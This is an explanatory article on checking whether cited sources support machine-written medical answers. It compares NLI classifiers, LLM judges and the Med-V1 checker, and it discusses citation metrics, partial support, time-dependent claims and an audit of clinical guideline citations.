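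Several MEDIQA teams expanded abbreviations before running their classifiers. Pugaliya and colleagues took their list of expansions from Wikipedia and had to remove entries for ordinary words, such as "IS" and "BE", by hand. Expansion is less necessary with larger language models. In *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), accuracy on "PAC" in the sense of post-anaesthesia care rose from 60% for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to 89% for one with 65 billion. Current models probably do better than these 2023 ones, at least when the surrounding text makes the meaning clear, which may not be the case in a note of a few words.

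### Time in patient notes

A true statement about a patient can become false within days. Suppose a note reads, "Took velmitrin until March, stopped because of nausea." It entails that the patient has taken velmitrin and contradicts the claim that she was still taking it in April. If an older note lists velmitrin among her current medications, a filter that ignores dates would accept that note as support for the claim that she takes it today.

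Recent models still make errors of this kind. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that builds timelines from mental health records and an LLM judge that checks them. On 52 notes, human reviewers found 608 errors about time and the judge found 602, but many of these were different errors. The reviewers found 175 cases in which the system tied a fact too precisely to the hospital admission, mostly medications that the patient was already taking before admission, and the judge missed 169 of them. The judge also flagged errors that the reviewers had not, some of which may only reflect different views of how precise a date should be.

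Vague expressions add to the difficulty. In *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (2025), language models extracting chemotherapy dates from notes returned phrases such as "4 cycles" and "midway through chemo" as dates, despite instructions not to. Letting the models reason first reduced these errors considerably. One model's reasoning identified that "status post" places an event in the past without saying when.

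In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a language model answered questions about patients' records for two medical registries. The questions fell into six categories, one of which was the timing of events. The model's accuracy fell from 96% in the simplest category to 62% in the most ambiguous, but trained staff agreed with each other 98% of the time, so the answers were usually clear to people who knew the registry's rules. A filter's designer can supply some of the missing context by putting each note's date in the premise and the date the answer refers to in the hypothesis.

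## Medical entailment models compared with doctors' judgements

Clinicians wrote the examples in MedNLI, which can be used to train classifiers to check medical answers. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared such classifiers and general models with doctors in judging whether research abstracts supported statements in machine-written answers. On single citations, the three models specialized for medicine agreed with the doctors less than any of the five general models did.

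### Citing a source for every statement

Wang and colleagues wanted a system that answers a biomedical question in several statements and supports each one with abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The simplest method is to ask the language model for references, but this works badly. Llama-3-8B made up articles, while GPT-4o gave well-formed references that all dated from before 2018. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when models cited sources other than the retrieved passages. Reviewers could not confirm the existence of 77% of these references from Llama-3.1-8B and 13% of those from GPT-4o.

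Wang and colleagues therefore ran a new search for each statement and took the top three abstracts. A judge, which can be a person or a model, then decides whether a citation supports its statement fully, partly or not at all. Two measures summarize the verdicts:

citation recall = statements that their citations, taken together, fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement fully or partly / all citations

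The doctors' guidelines include the statement that fruits like apples are a rich source of vitamin C. One article calls oranges, strawberries and kiwis excellent sources, and another discusses the fibre in apples without mentioning vitamin C. Only the first article gives partial support, so precision is 1/2. Together, the articles do not establish the claim about apples, so recall is 0.

A system can have high recall and still cite bad sources. In one of the paper's examples, the system wrote that the US regulator had approved avelumab, a cancer drug, for some patients with bladder cancer, and it cited three abstracts. Wang and colleagues count the statement as fully supported. But one abstract summarizes the approval of a different drug, atezolizumab, and they note when discussing a competing system that another does not mention the approval, so the support must come almost entirely from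 the third.

### How much the filters helped

Wang and colleagues compared filters by keeping Llama-3-8B's answers to 618 yes-or-no BioASQ questions fixed and changing only how the system chose its citations.

| How the system chose citations | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| LLM picks from the passages retrieved for the question | 54.66 | 41.40 |
| New search for each statement, no filter | 65.69 | 47.69 |
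| New search, then a medical NLI model | 65.38 | 55.12 |
| New search, then an LLM | 65.78 | 60.95 |

Both filters raised precision and left recall almost unchanged. Removing an abstract cannot add support, so a filter cannot raise recall. The NLI model lowered recall by only 0.3 points. It may still have discarded some supporting abstracts, because recall does not fall if another citation supports the same statement.

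Both filters left many unsupportive citations in place. If they discarded no supporting citations, the NLI model must have removed about a quarter of the unsupportive ones and the LLM about two-fifths. After NLI filtering, 45% of the remaining citations still did not even partly support their statements. Wang and colleagues suggest using the NLI model when cost is the main constraint, since it is much cheaper to run.

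The LLM's lead of 5.8 points may come partly from the scoring. Wang and colleagues do not name the model that scored the citations, but the scoring prompt they print is written for an LLM. An LLM that picks citations and an LLM that grades them are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and each of those is scored as a success.

A modest overlap between the judge's mistakes and the LLM filter's could explain that filter's whole lead. If the judge accepts 80% of supportive citations and 20% of unsupportive ones, the subtraction formula described earlier gives the NLI filter a true precision of (0.5512 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 58.5%. If the judge accepts the same 80% of the LLM filter's supportive citations but, because of shared mistakes, 35% of its unsupportive ones, that filter's true precision is (0.6095 − 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.35) ≈ 57.7%. The acceptance rates are invented, but the example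 shows that doctors would have to grade both filters' citations to settle which is better.

The search tool made a bigger difference than the filter. In a separate test that used the LLM filter throughout, BM25, an older method that matches keywords, reached a recall of 77.5 and a precision of 79.9, compared with 65.9 and 66.8 for MedCPT, which searches by meaning. For a statement about the peptide chlorotoxin, MedCPT returned an abstract about calitoxin, a different toxin.

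### How closely the models agreed with the doctors

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each choose "fully supported" half the time, they will agree on 50% of statements by chance. A kappa of 0.26 then means they agree on 63% of statements, 0.59 means about 80%, and 0.83 means about 92%.

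In the table, the recall column is for the two-way choice of whether all the citations together fully support the statement. The precision column is for a three-way choice about one citation.

| Compared with the doctors | Specialized for medicine | Kappa, recall | Kappa, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFive-MedNLI | yes | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| JSL-MedPhi2-2.7B | yes | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| UltraMedical | yes | 0.45 | 0.22 |
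| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | no | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Another doctor | – | 0.83 | 0.66 |

SciFive-MedNLI's low scores are not very surprising, because it was trained on single sentences from patients' notes, whereas the premise here was one or more research abstracts. The NLI labels also do not match the three levels of support, since "neutral" covers both an abstract that establishes half of the statement and one on an unrelated subject.

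Wang and colleagues do not report how many statements the doctors judged, so nobody can calculate margins of error for these figures. A kappa of 0.5 would have a margin of roughly ±0.17 with 100 statements and about ±0.085 with 400. The sample appears to have been small. To four decimal places, GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same kappa as GPT-4o for precision (0.4075) and as GPT-4o-mini for recall (0.3834). Two such matches would be unlikely with many examples.

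SciFive-MedNLI trails Llama-3.1-8B by 0.33 on recall and 0.35 on precision. A gap that large would probably hold up even with 100 examples, but the order of the general models might not. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing Llama-3.1-8B over GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama and Mistral may have seen more medical literature in training, but outsiders cannot check this. Another possible explanation is that the doctors applied a stricter standard than GPT-4o. Under the guidelines, they could mark a statement as fully supported only if the citations explicitly supported every key term, whereas GPT-4o may have filled gaps in the citations from its own knowledge.

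All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well agree more closely with the doctors. The doctors' agreement with each other will probably remain a useful benchmark, since we can hardly expect a model to agree with one doctor more closely than a second doctor does.

### Knowledge that the passage leaves out

Wang and colleagues use the claim "Cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19" to show why checkers need medical knowledge. An abstract might report only that many critical patients had raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A doctor would immediately recognise this as cardiac injury, even if the abstract never used the term.

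The correct label for this pair depends on the standard. Under Korman and colleagues' definition, the abstract entails the claim if the typical reader is a doctor. Under Wang and colleagues' own guidelines, it does not fully support the claim, because "cardiac injury" is a key term that the abstract does not explicitly address. Kim and colleagues told their reviewers to choose partial support whenever a reader needs outside knowledge to complete the inference.

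A filter that used no background medical knowledge would reject much good evidence, because researchers write for colleagues and do not explain what troponin is. But a filter that uses everything learned in training may accept passages that contribute nothing. For example, a language model has probably learned that severe COVID-19 often damages the heart, so it might accept any abstract about severe COVID-19 as support for that true claim, even if the abstract contains no evidence for it.

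A reasonable compromise is to let the checker use knowledge of what terms and tests mean, but not of research findings. For example, the checker could assume that raised troponin indicates heart damage, which is close to a definition, but the abstract should supply the finding that critical COVID-19 patients often have heart damage. The line is not always clear. A checker that has learned to associate raised troponin with heart attacks might also accept it as proof that a patient had one, which it isn't, because other illnesses also damage the heart.

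A developer can enforce the compromise by making the checker write out the missing step as an extra premise, such as "Raised troponin indicates cardiac injury". The system can then show this sentence to the user, ideally with its own source. The developer can also test the claim against the extra premise alone. If the checker still accepts the claim, its verdict does not depend on the passage.

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) takes the outside knowledge from a knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease. The system splits an answer into atomic claims and, for each one, combines an NLI verdict on the retrieved evidence with a signal of whether the claim is consistent with the graph. A graph is easier to inspect than a language model's memory. But an evidence filter should keep the two results separate, because a claim can agree with the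 graph even if the cited passage is unrelated to it.

### Partial support

Partial support seems to be very common in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl and colleagues, 2024) for the figure that evidence only partly supported 62.4% of claims in medical fact-checking. If that is typical, the rule for partial support is one of the most important choices in a filter's design, because it determines the outcome for most medical claims.

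Wang and colleagues' judge gives partial support a score of 0.5, but citation precision counts a partly supportive citation as a full success, and citation recall counts a partly supported statement as a failure. The LLM filter's precision of 60.95 may therefore include many citations that leave something important unsupported.

A source may also support only part of a statement. For the statement "Velmitrin lowers HbA1c and is safe in pregnancy", a trial report might establish the first half and not mention pregnancy. If the system splits the statement into two atomic claims, it can cite the report for the first and drop the second, which has no support.

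Splitting does not help in the apple example, where an article about oranges counts as partial support for a claim about apples, which contain far less vitamin C. The guidelines also allow partial support when an article discusses a class of treatments and the statement names one of them. By the same reasoning, a judge might well decide that the velmitrin trial in adults partly supports the claim about children. A system could then have perfect citation precision and still give a parent the false reassurance that the filter is supposed to prevent. For anything a patient will read, the filter should require full support.

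Even doctors find partial support difficult to judge. Their kappa was 0.83 when they chose between full support and anything less, but 0.66 when partial support was a separate option. Kim and colleagues merged partial and full support before measuring how well their reviewers agreed about passages. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.76 for 1,280 pairs of passage and statement. Readers can infer little from this about how well the reviewers could tell partial from full support. Kim and colleagues' finding that 22% of retrieved passages supported a required statement also includes partial support, so the share that gave full support may be considerably lower.

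### Right answers with poor support, and wrong answers with good support

Wang and colleagues varied what Llama-3-8B read before answering and found that answering more questions correctly did not necessarily lead to better citations. In every case, the system chose its citations after answering, with a new search for each statement and no filter.

| What the model read first | Correct answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
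|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.36% | 59.05 | 52.93 |
| Retrieved abstracts | 82.85% | 49.01 | 42.77 |
| Abstracts known to answer the question | 94.34% | 57.46 | 43.20 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 11.5 points and lowered citation recall by 10 points. A developer who chose between these systems by their citation scores would pick the least accurate one. Wang and colleagues point out that a citation can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question. Citation recall may also depend on how general the statements are. A model answering from memory tends to write general statements that many abstracts support, such as that obesity raises the risk of diabetes. A model that has just read a study may make narrower claims, and the second search may not find that study again.

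Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, found a similar split with four language models that wrote their own citations to PubMed abstracts. With three or five abstracts per question, the sources supported only 27% to 41% of the citations. Giving the models documents known to contain the answer improved the answers but did not substantially improve the citations, so better search would not be enough to fix them. An NLI model, a version of DeBERTa, checked the citations. Since NLI models have tended to reject too much, the true share of good citations may be somewhat higher.

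The figures for whole responses are even worse. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* covers seven language models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by their own sources. This standard is demanding because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each statement had an independent 95% chance of being supported, a response with ten statements would still fail about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

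The opposite case, a wrong answer with a supporting passage, is harder to filter out. Kim and colleagues describe several errors that retrieval introduced. GPT-4o at first judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal, which was correct for the patient in question, but changed its answer after retrieval supplied a passage that gave 25 as the upper limit in a different context. The passage entails that 28 is above its limit, so an entailment check could easily accept the new answer. Asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, the models described the length of flu seasons instead of how long a person stays ill. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her. Sources could support every statement in such answers. If the hypothesis includes the question, the filter should catch the last two errors,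 but not the first unless the hypothesis also includes the patient's details.

A passage can also be out of date. In *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) give an example in which an old study led to the wrong answer and a more recent one led to the right answer. An NLI model that classified both studies correctly would still accept the old one as support for the wrong answer. Vladika and Matthes found that favouring recent and frequently cited articles improved results, which suggests that a medical filter should use a document's date as well as its text.

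Judging whether a passage supports a statement may be easier than judging whether the statement is true. Kim and colleagues' medical experts agreed fairly well about support, with an alpha of 0.76, but only moderately about truth, with an alpha of 0.51. The difference probably arose partly because most of the statements were true, and measures like alpha tend to be low when one label dominates.

### Filtering passages before the model answers

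Retrieval improved accuracy on BioASQ, but in Kim and colleagues' study it lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses without any factual error from 68% to 62%. The questions probably explain much of the difference. BioASQ's questions come with PubMed articles that answer them, so the search has relevant articles to find. Kim and colleagues used real patients' questions and long exam cases, and the top 16 passages supported only 33% of the statements that a correct answer had to contain. The first passage was irrelevant for 82% of the exam cases.

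Using more passages can make answers less accurate. Vladika and Matthes used a DeBERTa model trained on NLI to judge each question against each retrieved PubMed abstract, and took the majority verdict as the answer. On 327 yes-or-no questions about everyday health, the F1 score fell from 62.9 with one abstract to 55.2 with five and 44.6 with 100. It also fell on two other test sets. More abstracts helped only on BioASQ, where F1 rose from 58.8 with one to 65.4 with ten, then dropped to 61.2 with 100. Majority voting avoids the main weakness of the maximum rule, since one false acceptance cannot decide the outcome. But it gives the hundredth abstract as much weight as the first, so many weak abstracts can outvote a good one.

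Kim and colleagues instead tried to remove the irrelevant passages. They tested their trained filter and two prompted ones on the 3,200 passages that experts had labelled, 16 per question. The published precision and recall imply the following averages per question:

| Filter | Relevant passages kept | Irrelevant passages kept | Share of kept passages that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 22% |
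| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 2.0 | 2.1 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.1 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the experts' labels | 2.3 | 1.6 | 59% |

Training improved Llama on both counts, and Kim and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough. GPT-4o was by far the strictest model. It let through the fewest irrelevant passages but discarded two-thirds of the relevant ones, which would be a serious loss if the passages were meant to inform the answering model. None of the three models is accurate enough to decide by itself which passages a patient is shown as sources.

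The next table shows how the trained filter affected Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with 16 retrieved passages, on up to 500 questions from each exam. In the last column, the model also rewrote the search query.

| Exam | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval, filtered | Filtered, with rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
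| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 20.6% |

Filtering added about six points on MedQA and MedMCQA and two on MedXpertQA, and made little or no difference on the other two benchmarks. A filter can only choose among the passages the search found, so it cannot help much when none of them contains the answer.

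To address that problem, the model first answers the question with its reasoning, and the system uses this response as the new search query. On MedQA questions, the trained filter classified 32% of the passages found this way as relevant, compared with 13% for the original questions. But the search now looks for text that resembles the model's answer. If that answer is wrong, the search may well return passages that seem to support it, and the filter will have more of them to reject.

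## A small model trained to check claims against PubMed abstracts

SciFive-MedNLI had learned from patients' notes rather than research abstracts. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, trained a checker on abstracts from the start. Most of them work at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed. Med-V1 reads a claim and one article's title and abstract, writes a short explanation and gives a score:

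| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −2 | The article clearly and directly refutes the claim |
| −1 | It gives mixed or indirect evidence against the claim |
| 0 | It does not address the claim or says too little about it |
| +1 | It gives indirect or tentative support |
| +2 | It explicitly and strongly supports the claim |

The instructions require a score of 0 if the article studies different patients, treatments or measurements from those in the claim. The velmitrin trial in adults should therefore score 0 for the claim about children, although some judges would call it partial support.

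Med-V1 has only three billion parameters, so a hospital could run it on its own computers. Its two versions are built on the general models Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

### Making 1.5 million training examples

Doctors could never label enough pairs to train such a model, so Jin and colleagues had language models produce both the claims and the labels:

1. The researchers sampled a million PubMed articles. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims from each, one that the article should support and one that it should refute.
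2. The search model MedCPT found the ten most similar abstracts in PubMed for each claim, which gave about 20 million pairs.
3. GPT-4o-mini scored every pair. The researchers kept the claims whose ten articles had received a mixture of supporting, neutral and contradicting scores.
4. Two stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini, scored the remaining pairs. A pair entered the training set only if at least two of the three models gave the same score and the third was within one point of it.

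A pair with scores of +2, +2 and +1 therefore gets a label of +2, while a pair with scores of +2, +2 and 0 is dropped. Of the 1,497,981 remaining pairs, 38% support the claim, 36% are neutral and 25% contradict it.

The separate search in the second step makes the examples more realistic because it can pair a claim with articles other than the one it was based on. In one example, GPT-4o-mini used an article to write the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplants more than aminocaproic acid does. The search then found another article in which the patients on aminocaproic acid lost the least blood, and the models labelled the pair a strong contradiction.

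The design also discourages the shortcut that Herlihy and Rudinger found in MedNLI, where the wording of a hypothesis often revealed its label. The same claim can appear with articles that support it and articles that refute it, so a classifier that ignored the article would do badly. The prompt for refuted claims also included an instruction for GPT-4o-mini to avoid simple negatives such as "no" and "not".

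Med-V1 first learned to imitate the explanations and scores. A second round of training rewarded it for scores close to the label:

reward = 0.5 × (2 − |predicted score − label|)

An exact match earns 1, an error of one point earns 0.5, and labeling a strong contradiction as strong support earns −1. This round raised average accuracy on the benchmark described below by only 0.8 points for the Llama version and 0.2 for the Qwen version, so most of the improvement came from the imitation training.

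### How far people agreed with the labels

Three annotators with biomedical training independently scored 100 of the training pairs, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus. Their first scores matched that consensus exactly in only 54, 57 and 69 cases. When Jin and colleagues grouped the scores into contradiction, neutral and support, the matches rose to 73, 75 and 78. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the strength of support or contradiction, but each annotator had still put roughly a quarter of the pairs in a different group from the consensus.

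The models' vote matched the consensus label for 74 of the 100 pairs on the five-point scale and 87 on the three-point scale. It matched more often than any annotator did, even though the annotators helped form the consensus. But the comparison favors the vote, because all 100 pairs came from the set on which the models had nearly agreed. Voting added little over the best single model. On the five-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B alone matched the consensus for 73 pairs, o3-mini for 70 and GPT-4o-mini for 62.

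Given these figures, tuning a medical filter on labels from one person per pair is risky, because discussion with a colleague would probably change many of those labels.

### Five datasets in one format

To test Med-V1, Jin and colleagues combined five existing datasets into a benchmark of 14,274 pairs. Each pair is labeled support, contradiction or not enough information, which corresponds to neutral. They count +1 and +2 as support, and −1 and −2 as contradiction.

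SciFact, the dataset introduced in *Fact or Fiction*, supplies 340 pairs. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had experts write roughly 1,400 scientific claims and paired them with abstracts that contain the evidence. The experts based the claims on sentences in which scientists cite other papers, so the claims are usually precise.

HealthVer supplies 903 pairs. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues introduced it in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (2021). They wanted health claims that people really make, because models trained on artificial claims might fail on real ones. The original pairs each claim with a short piece of evidence, but Jin and colleagues used a later version that pairs it with the whole abstract.

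MedAESQA is by far the largest dataset, with 9,106 pairs, and its task is the closest to what an evidence filter does. For *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected 30 machine-written answers to each of 40 popular questions from users of the health website MedlinePlus. At least three clinicians judged whether each cited abstract supported its sentence, and the majority judgment became the label. On average, 82% of the clinicians agreed with the label when it was "supporting", 68% when it was "contradicting" and 60% when it was "neutral". A two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so many of the contradicting and neutral labels must have had only a narrow majority.

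The other two datasets began as yes-or-no questions. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research articles, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The checker gets the article's abstract without its conclusion and must work out the answer from the results. BioASQ's questions come from biomedical experts. The Med-V1 benchmark includes 500 pairs from PubMedQA and 3,425 from BioASQ.

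A language model rewrote each question as a statement that is true if the answer is yes. The answer "yes" then became the label "support", "no" became "contradiction" and "maybe" became "not enough information". Some of the resulting claims are hard to test because they are vague. Wang and colleagues quote the PubMedQA question "Is anorectal endosonography valuable?", and a claim that this kind of ultrasound scan "is valuable" doesn't specify what it is valuable for.

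The final score is the plain average of the accuracies on the five datasets. MedAESQA has 64% of the pairs but a fifth of the weight, and one SciFact pair counts as much as 27 MedAESQA pairs.

### Why the scores converge

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 51.1% and 51.5% |
| Med-V1, built on each of them | 72.8% and 73.2% |
| Large models, including Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 71.7% to 73.6% |

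Med-V1 never trained on the labels of any of these datasets. About 8% of the benchmark's articles appear in its training data, but leaving them out lowered its average by at most 0.6 points. Training on synthetic pairs therefore made a small model perform as well as models many times its size.

Jin and colleagues attribute the convergence of scores at 73% or 74% partly to ambiguous claims, wrong labels and the rewriting of questions as claims, and they reject the conclusion that no checker can do better. Wrong labels lower even a perfect checker's score, so good checkers of different ability can score about the same on the benchmark, although they may differ on text with clean labels.

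Later results also suggest that scores above 74% are possible, at least on some of the datasets. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, trained BioLinkBERT, a small encoder, on all 10,590 of HealthVer's training examples and reached an F1 of 81.9%. On the same test, GPT-4o scored 53.2% and GPT-5 scored 42.4%. GPT-5 recognized 8.8% of the supported claims, mostly because it often answered that there was not enough information. Kumar had set it to use minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. Much of BioLinkBERT's lead must come from learning how HealthVer's annotators separated support from insufficient evidence, which a general model has to guess.

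A model may learn patterns from one dataset that are useless on others. In the version of SciFact that Kumar used, every example labelled "not enough information" has an empty evidence field. Models trained on it identified all of those examples, since the missing text was enough to give the label away. On HealthVer, where such examples do contain text, the same models' overall F1 fell to between 31.5% and 44.4%. Contradiction transferred worst, with BioLinkBERT trained on all of HealthVer reaching an F1 of only 29.1% on SciFact's refuted claims.

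Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, tested two newer models on 100 SciFact claims. Given the right abstracts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was correct on 86% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 79%. With so few claims, the gap could easily be chance. Both are small, cheap models, and neither Saqlain nor Kumar tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

When the Gemini models had to search PubMed themselves, they reached only 62%. Among claims for which SciFact lists an abstract as evidence, the models found a listed abstract for about a fifth. Using the claim itself as the search query found one for only 6%. Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers based on other articles, but the drop is large enough to matter for Med-V1, which Jin and colleagues tested only on ready-made pairs.

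### Two hundred disagreements with the benchmark

Two annotators reviewed 200 cases in which Med-V1's output differed from the benchmark's label, 20 from each dataset for each version of the model. They attributed about 70% of these differences to a debatable label or a bad claim.

One bad claim is that "a popular treatment" to calm the immune system in severely ill patients may help a few but harm many others. No abstract can settle this because the claim does not name the treatment. Another claim, that software exists for the automated analysis of FISH images (microscope pictures of labelled DNA), has a debatable label. The benchmark marks it as supported, but the abstract is about creating such images and does not discuss analysing them.

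The other cases were real mistakes, which Jin and colleagues divide into errors of knowledge and errors of reasoning. In their example of a knowledge error, the claim was that non-HDL cholesterol predicts the long-term outcome after a heart attack better than LDL cholesterol does. The abstract supports this, but Med-V1 misinterpreted the finding about LDL and classified the abstract as contradicting the claim. In the reasoning error, the claim was that febrile seizures (fits brought on by fever) lower the threshold for developing epilepsy. Med-V1's explanation included the caveat that the source did not directly confirm this, but its score still counted as support. A second program that compared each explanation with its score could catch some errors of this kind.

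If 70% of all the disagreements were excusable, Med-V1 would be clearly wrong on about 8% of the benchmark (0.27 × 0.30). The true figure is probably higher, because the annotators saw the model's explanation before judging, which may have swayed them, and nobody reviewed the pairs where Med-V1 agreed with a wrong label.

The review is also lenient about partial support. One MedAESQA sentence lists four treatments as effective against post-traumatic stress disorder: trauma-focused therapy, prolonged exposure, EMDR and stress management. The cited abstract covers only two of them. The benchmark's label is neutral, but Med-V1 predicted "partial agreement" and the annotators accepted its prediction. A filter that treats +1 as support would show a patient this abstract as evidence for all four treatments. A filter meant to require full support should accept only +2.

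### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

Jin and colleagues then used Med-V1 to check citations written by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both models answered MedAESQA's 40 questions under seven instructions about how to cite. With ordinary reference styles, Med-V1 found no support in the abstract for 43% to 56% of the claims whose citation matched a PubMed article. The two models had similar rates of unsupported claims. GPT-5 made far more claims, so it also produced more supported ones, up to 8.3 per answer compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o. Human experts averaged 10.3 supported claims per answer.

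Instructing the models to cite PubMed article numbers directly produced the worst results. Every number matched an article, but the article failed to support the claim 96% of the time for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. Saqlain found the same problem in newer models. The two Gemini models, answering from memory, cited 335 article numbers, of which 327 exist in PubMed. A language model from a different family judged only 3 of the 327 articles relevant. One article cited for a claim about immune signalling was called "The proper eyeglasses for children". A program that only checked whether the numbers exist would have passed nearly all of these citations.

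### Auditing clinical guidelines

A bad citation in a clinical guideline can do more harm than one in a chatbot's answer, because guidelines tell doctors how to treat patients. Jin and colleagues collected 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025 and extracted the sentences that cite a single source. GPT-4o-mini then removed sentences that could not be checked, leaving about 57,000 statement-abstract pairs.

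Med-V1 rated 24% of the statements as strongly supported and 30% as partially supported. It flagged about 5% as contradicted (1,600 partially and 1,100 strongly). The remaining 41% or so were neutral. Many of those citations may still be valid, with their evidence in the body of the article.

Two annotators then reviewed 100 flags, 50 of each kind, and confirmed 32 as real misattributions, 17 of which were about how well a treatment works. An earlier version of the study, with a single reviewer, had confirmed 28.

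In one confirmed case, a guideline states that the drug enoxaparin reduced the risk of dangerous blood clots by 32% compared with placebo. The cited abstract reports clots in 2.5% of patients on the drug and 4% on placebo, a reduction of 1.5/4 = 37.5%. The guideline slightly understates the benefit, an error unlikely to change anyone's treatment. A confirmed flag shows that a sentence doesn't match its source, but a doctor still has to judge whether the difference matters.

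Of the other 68 flags, some involved statements too poorly worded to check, and others involved abstracts that lacked the necessary detail, which the full article might contain. Some were mistakes by Med-V1, and the annotators put the rest in a category for other explanations.

About one flag in three was confirmed, so a program should not delete or correct flagged citations automatically. The flags are much more useful as a list of citations for a person to check. The sample implies that about 700 to 1,000 of the 2,700 flags are real misattributions. The range depends on how the 32 confirmed cases divide between partial and strong contradictions, and it does not allow for sampling error. If these were the only misattributions, someone checking guideline citations at random would have to read 60 to 80 to find one, compared with about three on the flagged list.

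The flags save less work if Med-V1 missed many misattributions. The audit can't show how many it missed, because the annotators reviewed only flagged citations. If Med-V1 missed half, someone checking citations at random would need to read 30 to 40 to find one misattribution, still about ten times as many as with the flags.

Jin and colleagues argue that large models are too expensive for work on this scale, but an audit of 57,000 citations is not a very strong example. Kumar reports that GPT-5 cost about $0.58 per thousand checks at early-2026 prices, so the whole audit would cost about $33. Kumar's checks were shorter and included no written explanation, but even at ten times the price the audit would cost about $330. A small model also lets a hospital keep patients' records on its own machines.

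### What an abstract leaves out

Med-V1 was trained only on titles and abstracts because many full articles are not freely available. An abstract gives the main findings in about 270 words and usually omits most side effects, subgroups and methodological details. Suppose a guideline cites a trial report for the claim that velmitrin caused nausea in 15% of patients. The full report has this figure in a table, but the abstract may mention only HbA1c. The correct verdict on the abstract would then be neutral, and a filter that requires support would discard a sound citation.

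The full text can also support a claim that the abstract seems to contradict. The abstract might report that velmitrin had no effect on weight overall, while a later table shows that patients over 65 lost weight. A careless checker would then judge the claim that older patients lost weight to be wrong, although the article supports it.

Jin and colleagues suggest adding a search step that picks the relevant sections of the full article. This would bring back the difficulties of long documents, such as evidence split between the methods and the results. It would take less work to check the abstract first and open the full article only for citations labeled neutral or contradicted. In the guideline audit, the program would then have skipped more than half of the full articles.

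### Weak studies and conflicting ones

A score of +2 means that the abstract supports the claim, however weak the study, so a report on six patients and a trial of 6,000 can both receive it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real fact-checking also has to consider a study's design, its risk of bias and whether its results apply to other patients.

When studies conflict, a filter that looks for one supporting abstract would accept both the claim that aprotinin is better than aminocaproic acid and the opposite claim, each with a real citation. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) checks each medical claim against ten passages together and adds a fourth verdict, "ambiguous", for passages that conflict. Users then learn that the evidence conflicts, but not which study to believe.

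To judge a body of evidence, doctors usually rely on systematic reviews, in which experts gather and weigh the studies on a question. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models can do the same job. This is much harder than entailment, and a filter that sees one abstract at a time cannot do it.

### Associations and non-significant results

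A single word can make a claim wrong, such as "prevents" when the study found only an association. Suppose hospital records show that patients on velmitrin broke fewer hips than patients on older drugs. This entails that velmitrin was associated with fewer hip fractures among those patients, but not that it prevents them, because doctors may have given the new drug to younger people.

Guideline writers make this mistake too. In one of the confirmed misattributions, they called childhood obesity the most common risk factor for heart and metabolic disease, but the source they cited reports a weak *negative* association between childhood body mass index and metabolic measurements after adjusting for body mass index, presumably in adulthood. But obese children often become obese adults, so childhood obesity could still lead to disease through adult obesity, an effect the adjustment removes.

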